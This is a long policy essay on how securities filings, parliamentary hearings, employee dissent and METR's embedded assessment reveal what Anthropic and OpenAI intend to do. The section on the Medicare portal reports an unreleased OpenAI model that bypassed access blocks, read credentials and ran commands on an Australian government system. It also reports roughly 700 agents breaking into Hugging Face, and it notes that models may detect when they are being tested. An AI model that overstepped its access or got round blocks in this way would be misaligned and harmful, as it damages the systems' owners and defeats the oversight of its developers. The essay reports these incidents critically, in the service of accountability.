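The best evidence that securities law made Anthropic more candid is how a paragraph about the speed of its research changed across the three public versions of the filing, which Zinner compared. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had already failed to notice one in time. In the same amendment, it said it "may imminently meet" the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for automated AI research, and in the 10 November version it said it had met that threshold.

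Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. This is consistent with the decision, because the policy allows either a single model or the overall pace of progress to meet the threshold. But anyone who read only the system card would have missed the decision, which was the more important news.

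American law encourages the first change, from "may" to "has". In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. SEC staff also question companies about their drafts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing, then filled it in on 2 November. It adds that not every such change comes from an SEC comment. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence some weeks after a review ends, so outsiders may later learn who prompted Anthropic's admission.

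An admission of a past failure is more useful than a warning, because records can prove or disprove it. Anthropic's decision about the threshold is harder to check because, according to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models the company had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

### What investors don't need to know

Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, but regulators and rivals often care about other facts. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, drawing on Reuters' reading of a draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it competed for limited funds with computing power and pay. The draft included no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI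 research went to safety during a sample week in July. An investor might reasonably regard that percentage as a detail, but a regulator checking whether Anthropic was keeping its promises would want it for every week of the year.

In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that models may notice when someone is testing them, and called this a significant limit on its ability to assess their safety. This disclosure is useful, but companies have an incentive to list every possible risk in their risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable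 Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a warning that the damages from a disaster could be too large to insure.

Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. The accusation is less persuasive for a prospectus, because warnings there make it harder for investors to claim that they weren't told about the risks. But this legal benefit also makes the warnings weak evidence that Anthropic takes the dangers seriously, since a reckless developer with good lawyers would include them too.

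The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Accountants audit the company's annual accounts, but securities law does not require an audit of what the company says about the safety of its models.

Companies must also file their most important contracts with the registration statement, but SEC rules let them remove terms that are not material and that they treat as confidential. They must mark each removal, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. A delivery date in a contract for computer chips might show a rival when Anthropic expects to train its next model. Anthropic could fairly argue that one date is not material to a $2 trillion business, and remove it. Removing cancellation terms is harder to justify, because they show how much a pause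 would cost.

### Would shareholders let it slow down?

In June, Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its S-1 registration statement three days before it published its case for slowing AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, argued that the S-1's governance pages would show how much weight that case deserved, but the financial pages matter at least as much.

According to The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, which would not quite cover those payments even if it had no other costs. Paying the remaining $826 billion or so would take another 12 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is therefore counting on rapid growth. If it paused for two years while competitors took its customers, it might struggle to pay for computers it has already promised to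 rent.

Anthropic's finances make a promise to delay a model by a few months believable. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times expected it to receive about $79.4 billion from the offering. The total is about three times the commitments due in the next year, which lends some support to Amodei's claim that the listing made it easier for Anthropic to do the right thing. A promise to wait for years while rivals carried on would be much less believable, even if Amodei meant it.

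Public shareholders could not vote Anthropic's leaders out, whether for slowing down or for breaking a safety promise. The seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so they would not personally lose money if the share price fell. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and many of them own shares whose value depends on growth.

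Control could also pass to different people. International Business Times reports that if the company holding the founders' special share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The Trust would then have much more power over Anthropic. Unlike at most companies, an outsider worried that Anthropic's aims might change can at least read in advance how its control would change.

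Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal status makes a promise to slow down somewhat more believable, because a shareholder who sued over lost profits would have to challenge a balancing decision that the law requires directors to make. But Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, sets no specific weight for safety and gives directors wide discretion.

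Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model could not use this law to argue that the directors should have waited. OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, so a regulator cannot use that status to tell which of the two companies is more likely to stop.

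## OpenAI questioned by legislators, reporters and its own staff

A prospectus covers what securities law requires and what the company's lawyers choose to include. Legislators, reporters and employees can also raise subjects the company would rather avoid. Some political scientists argue that this kind of scrutiny lets foreigners judge a democracy's real intentions. OpenAI's experience is a test of whether such scrutiny can also reveal an AI developer's intentions.

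### Why open argument might expose a plan

In *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that democracies make policy too publicly to hide aggressive aims for long. He was responding to the usual explanation of why two states that want only to be safe might fight, which is that neither can tell a peaceful neighbour from an aggressor posing as one. A government planning a war of conquest has to win over ministers, legislators, officials and newspapers, and foreigners can follow the debate. If they hear no sign of such a plan over several years, the government probably has none.

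Yoder and Spaniel (2022) make a related argument with a formal model in *Costly Concealment*. A hostile government can hide its planning only by monitoring its own officials and restricting what they tell each other, which makes its policies worse. When planning is hard to hide, the absence of hostile signals is evidence of good intentions, even if the government makes no sacrifice to prove them. A company that secretly meant to break its safety promises would face a similar problem, because it would need many engineers to carry out the plan and would have to keep them quiet.

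Schultz (1998), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, added an opposition party to a model of crisis signaling. The government and the opposition each declare whether they support using force, a foreign state responds to both declarations, and voters later judge the result. The opposition gains by objecting if the government is bluffing and the opposition expects the bluff to fail, but it will look foolish later if it objects to a real threat that is likely to succeed. The foreign state can therefore treat the opposition's support as confirmation of the threat, because the opposition would have gained by exposing a bluff. Schultz found that adding an opposition makes war less likely.

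Competitors, hostile legislators, reporters and former employees may all gain from contradicting a company, even though companies have no official opposition. If OpenAI says it has paused a training run and none of them disputes it, the claim becomes more believable, provided they were in a position to know whether it was true.

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord were much less optimistic in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999). They examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, in which neither side wanted war, and four led to war anyway. According to *Too Much Information*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, openness often made matters worse. In 1967 President Nasser of Egypt could follow Israeli politics closely, but the press emphasised the most belligerent statements and the divisions over how to respond. With so much material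 available, he could find support for whatever he already believed, and he concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis.

Finel and Lord also blame the press for worsening an 1898 dispute between Britain and France over the Upper Nile. Newspapers in both countries played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Schultz later used the same crisis to support his own theory, because the Liberal opposition's support for the British government helped convince France that the threat was serious. The two interpretations are compatible because the Liberals made a single clear statement that they had a reason not to make, whereas the newspapers printed dozens of opinions from people who would not decide anything.

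Rosato (2014) objects more broadly, in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals what it wants. Kydd and three other scholars replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). AI companies are harder to read than democracies in one respect. They hold most of their policy debates in private, so outsiders depend on someone making a company answer questions or someone inside it talking.

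### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, running in an internal training and evaluation environment, entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model's task was to research public spending on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the model bypassed repeated access blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

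OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The public found out in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach to the United Nations General Assembly.

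On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised, as OpenAI had in a blog post the week before. The committee's questions also brought out some information less flattering to the company.

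Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Australian government therefore depended on the company's goodwill to learn about the breach of its own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

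Kwon also made some promises that outsiders can check. He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and would review its agents' activity back to November 2025. He said it now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in ways they shouldn't. As evidence, he said this monitoring had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours the week before. That is much faster than 84 days, but it is a single case that the company chose to mention.

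The committee's 12 members came from the governing Labor party, the opposition Liberals and the independents, so several of them had a political motive to object, as Schultz's theory requires. But they lacked the knowledge to do so, because none of them could compare Kwon's answers with OpenAI's records. They also had no way to check the statement by Anthropic's Dave Orr that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, though he may well have been right.

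### Canberra's response

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. It published the recommendations but withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore knows what officials want to change, but not which findings persuaded them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra, so the government too had some reason to prefer a quiet review.

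The coverage supports Finel and Lord's complaint about noise. News reports variously put the number of government sites the agents had entered at three, four or at least five. Reuters' headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), presented compulsory reporting as settled, but the recommendation was for the government to "consider" it. Albanese had separately promised national standards requiring companies to notify the government of incidents. A developer could conclude either that Australia was certain to impose the duty or that it was still negotiable.

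The hearing led to no punishment. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law and that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability or redress. In Australia, transparency did at least speed up the drafting of rules. The government now plans a safety regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by a model. It intends to introduce an AI bill next year.

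### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then said so publicly, which counts in its favour, though by then Hugging Face's investigators had good reason to keep looking for the source.

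Early reports understated the attack's size. Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, a collection of expert comments from July, described a single agent that had gone rogue during a test. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had given METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, access to internal records. The victim had already made the attack public, but legislators and reporters could not have counted the agents themselves, so the public learned how large it was because OpenAI let outsiders look.

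Two investigations in Washington could go further than the Australian hearing. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

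The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, as can a Senate committee that issues a subpoena. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so rivals may learn little from this one unless the agency sues or reaches a settlement. California's suit, which accuses OpenAI of withholding details of more than 80 losses of control, could bring records into open court sooner.

### What silence meant before 2024

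Employees know more about a developer's plans than any senator does. Kydd's theory suggests that if hundreds of them know what a company intends and none contradicts its public account, the account is probably true. This inference was unsafe at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not know that it might explain former employees' silence.

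Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, had already refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. He said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He had good reason to think the money was gone when he refused, which makes his refusal one of the clearest costly signals in the history of AI companies. It shows that he was sincere, though he could still have misjudged OpenAI.

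In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

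A simple calculation shows how much fear reduces the value of silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is misdescribing its safety plans. If it is, an employee will say so 80% of the time. If it isn't, someone will make a mistaken accusation 5% of the time. When nobody speaks, the chance that the company is misdescribing its plans falls to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.725 ≈ 8%

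Now suppose that employees are afraid, and that only 10% of misdescribed plans come to light:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.27 / 0.935 ≈ 29%

An outsider can learn almost nothing from the staff's silence at the second company. An honest developer should therefore want its staff to feel free to contradict it, because their silence is then evidence for its claims.

### Three dismissals

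Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and on 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

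Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), their letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

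OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

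Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because a company with a serious leak would be reluctant to describe what had leaked, and a company that wanted to silence critics could also claim a leak and decline to describe it. OpenAI could still have given the researchers written reasons without revealing anything to the public. If Korbak is right that it didn't, that counts against the company.

Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive information. He said the passage OpenAI considered confidential was about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If so, the company kept its expected timetable secret, though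 few facts would be more useful to rivals and regulators.

The 2026 dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, whichever side is right about them. CNBC (2026) quoted Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid to talk and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description. Monitoring and restrictions, which Yoder and Spaniel say have drawbacks for a government, also harm a company, because frightened safety researchers are less likely to report problems to their own managers.

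The letter did have one useful effect. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that preserving the ability to monitor advanced models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said that within weeks it would announce details of its contracts with outside assessors. It signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, though Mowshowitz notes that the agreements limit which employees the assessors can talk to.

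### What the law protects

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover all three researchers if their jobs included managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected, but his conversations with METR probably would not be, because the law does not list outside assessors or journalists among the people an employee may tell.

California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who testify to a public body's inquiry, and federal law protects those who report securities violations to the SEC. Both mainly cover suspected breaches of the law. A developer that quietly drops a voluntary promise may not have broken any law, so an employee who reveals the change could have no protection, even though outsiders most need this kind of news. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would extend federal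 protection to reports of serious dangers from AI, but it would still not protect an employee who went to a newspaper.

Employees can also argue about policy in public without revealing secrets. In July 2026 industry insiders did so in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on how quickly developers should advance. Such a letter is closer to the open policy debate Kydd had in mind than to whistleblowing. It shows outsiders what some well-informed people think their employers should do, and it gives executives something to answer. Two months later Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

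An open letter is weak evidence of what any company has decided. A rival that concluded from it that American developers were about to slow down would be making Nasser's mistake of confusing a debate inside the other side with its policy. The letter is still useful to a rival as a warning that some of the people needed to carry out a reckless plan might refuse.

### Can legislators learn plans in advance?

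The Australian hearing mostly went over past events, because committee members knew about the Medicare breach and could ask about it in detail, but had no way to ask about a future training run that nobody had told them about. Kwon's most useful answer about the future was that the share of OpenAI's computing power going to alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage".

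In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new safety team, called Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI closed it that week. In a July 2024 letter to Altman about safety, several US senators asked whether the company would keep its promise. OpenAI replied that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company.

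Kwon's percentage uses a different base from the 2023 promise, so it cannot show whether OpenAI kept that promise. But if the share had to increase substantially to reach the low double digits, it must have been well below that before. Legislators could learn much more by asking for the same figure every year, with a fixed definition of alignment work.

Reporters sometimes find out about changes of plan before legislators do. Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, left the role in less than a year, and the company announced neither change. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported the second in April 2025, some weeks after it happened. By then, OpenAI had divided the work among several teams. OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework shortly after the reporter asked for comment. The timing may have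 been a coincidence, but the public learned about the new framework and the change of leadership on the same day.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need information before developers build catastrophically dangerous systems, and even before they build systems that can automate AI research. It recommends requiring reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protecting whistleblowers. It warns that without these measures, a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The Medicare agent was an unreleased model, so a government would have missed it even by examining every product on the market.

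A duty to report has to begin with an event that the company cannot delay recognising. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses a proposal that states notify legislators about harmful military uses of AI, and concedes that a government could avoid the duty by never formally deciding that the harm had occurred. A reporting law would have the same gap if its deadline ran from the end of a company's investigation, because the company could wait until it understood more of the facts, as OpenAI wished to do before telling Australia. Running the deadline from the first credible sign of a breach would close most of this gap.

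Legislators could learn more about future plans in closed sessions. A company might tell a small committee when it expects to start its next large training run, and what result would make it stop the run, if members were legally required to keep the answer secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly recommends that an oversight board inside the company share information about internally used models with selected outsiders. The rest of the legislature would have to trust the committee, but the committee could call the company back six months later and compare what it had done with what it had said.

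Australia's proposals would make some of this routine. The Guardian reports that the duties under consideration include publishing safety frameworks, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents promptly. In the meantime, the committee in Sydney could hold Kwon to his promise by asking him for the dates on which OpenAI discovered each incident it has found since October and told the victim.

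## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The legislators who questioned OpenAI in Sydney could not compare its answers with its internal records, but an assessor working inside the company might be able to. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that all frontier developers give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", a phrase quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. These assessors, whom the companies call embedded evaluators, would check whether a developer was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and judge whether its models behaved as intended. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

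### Accenture and METR

On 18 September Anthropic announced that it would work with the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

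One objection is that Accenture has financial reasons to go easy on Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but would like government or pooled funds to pay in the long run. The two companies also agreed in December 2025 to sell Claude to large organisations together, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 staff to use it. A damaging report could therefore lose Accenture a client and make its own consulting harder to sell.

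Anthropic has compared embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they don't earn money by selling its products. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said an outside evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Accenture falls short of the requirement for financial independence.

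METR comes closer to meeting the conditions. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free tokens, the units they use to measure model use. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

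Under these terms Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

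A month after Amodei's pledge, METR was the only assessor with the access he had described. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The evaluators' influence therefore depends largely on what they can tell people outside the company.

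### A study that began earlier

On 5 November METR published a long assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment did not come from Amodei's pledge, though it looked like the pledge's first result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, explained that the company had begun the process with METR earlier in the year and that it was separate from the embedded evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

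The study's subject matters to rivals and regulators because dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A government that expects to have two years to prepare may have only one. Outsiders can see when a company launches a product, but not the models it uses internally to build its next models.

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. The topics were wide-ranging but agreed beforehand, and they excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met frequently with METR's staff and gathered data for them.

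Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in the main stages of training, and figures on computing power and headcount. METR also saw internal surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

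METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic gave it no compensation for the work except free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic had much more control over publication than it has under the October arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company could redact any non-public information. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

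### Measuring the acceleration

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one score. This avoids the problem that a single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones.

Epoch's method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

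score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software then finds the values that best fit all the known results. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, one more point of capability raises that to 73%. But a model already four points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2%, and another point takes it only to 99.3%. When models do this well on most of the tests, small errors can greatly change the estimate of their capability. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this position.

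METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR could date models that Anthropic never released by the day when most employees got access.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone one could still argue that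 there had been a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to sustain.

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

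When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. At 1.4, a year would have brought about 17 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 23 months at 1.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration came from the low starting point. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive than it was.

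METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team agreed. According to the German translation of its summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had expected an acceleration to require a large increase in other inputs, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. The team seems to have changed its mind partly because of evidence it could not publish.

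METR's factor of two uses a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the policy set its threshold against the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR used a later and shorter period. If progress was already faster in that later period, doubling METR's baseline would mean faster progress than doubling Anthropic's.

### How much of it was AI?

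METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Suppose that Anthropic is now progressing at exactly twice its old rate. The increase equals one times the old rate, and AI's share is

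0.80 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

so without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. If the true acceleration were only 1.3, AI's contribution would be 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24. The uncertainty about the total therefore carries over into AI's contribution, before anyone questions the 80%. METR called that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers had no consensus on it.

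Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity differs from the company's rate of progress.

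Both figures could nevertheless be roughly right. Suppose that a researcher used to spend half of each project writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the whole project takes

½ × 1/12 + ½ = 13/24

or 54% of the time it used to, and the researcher finishes projects about 1.85 times as fast. Some of the extra experiments will also lead nowhere. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them.

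METR heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Staff saw early signs that this might change soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

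### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below draws on METR's table and the published findings.

| Subject | What METR could tell the public | What Anthropic removed |
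|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Growth in AECI, with its range of uncertainty | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | METR saw no significant one for the next 12 months | The details behind this finding |
| Future models | Progress could accelerate further | The forecasts METR saw |
| METR's access | A summary of the kinds of data | The detailed description of the data |

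Algorithmic progress means getting more capability from the same amount of computing power. It matters a lot here because METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Readers can therefore learn more from the published material about how fast Anthropic is moving than about why.

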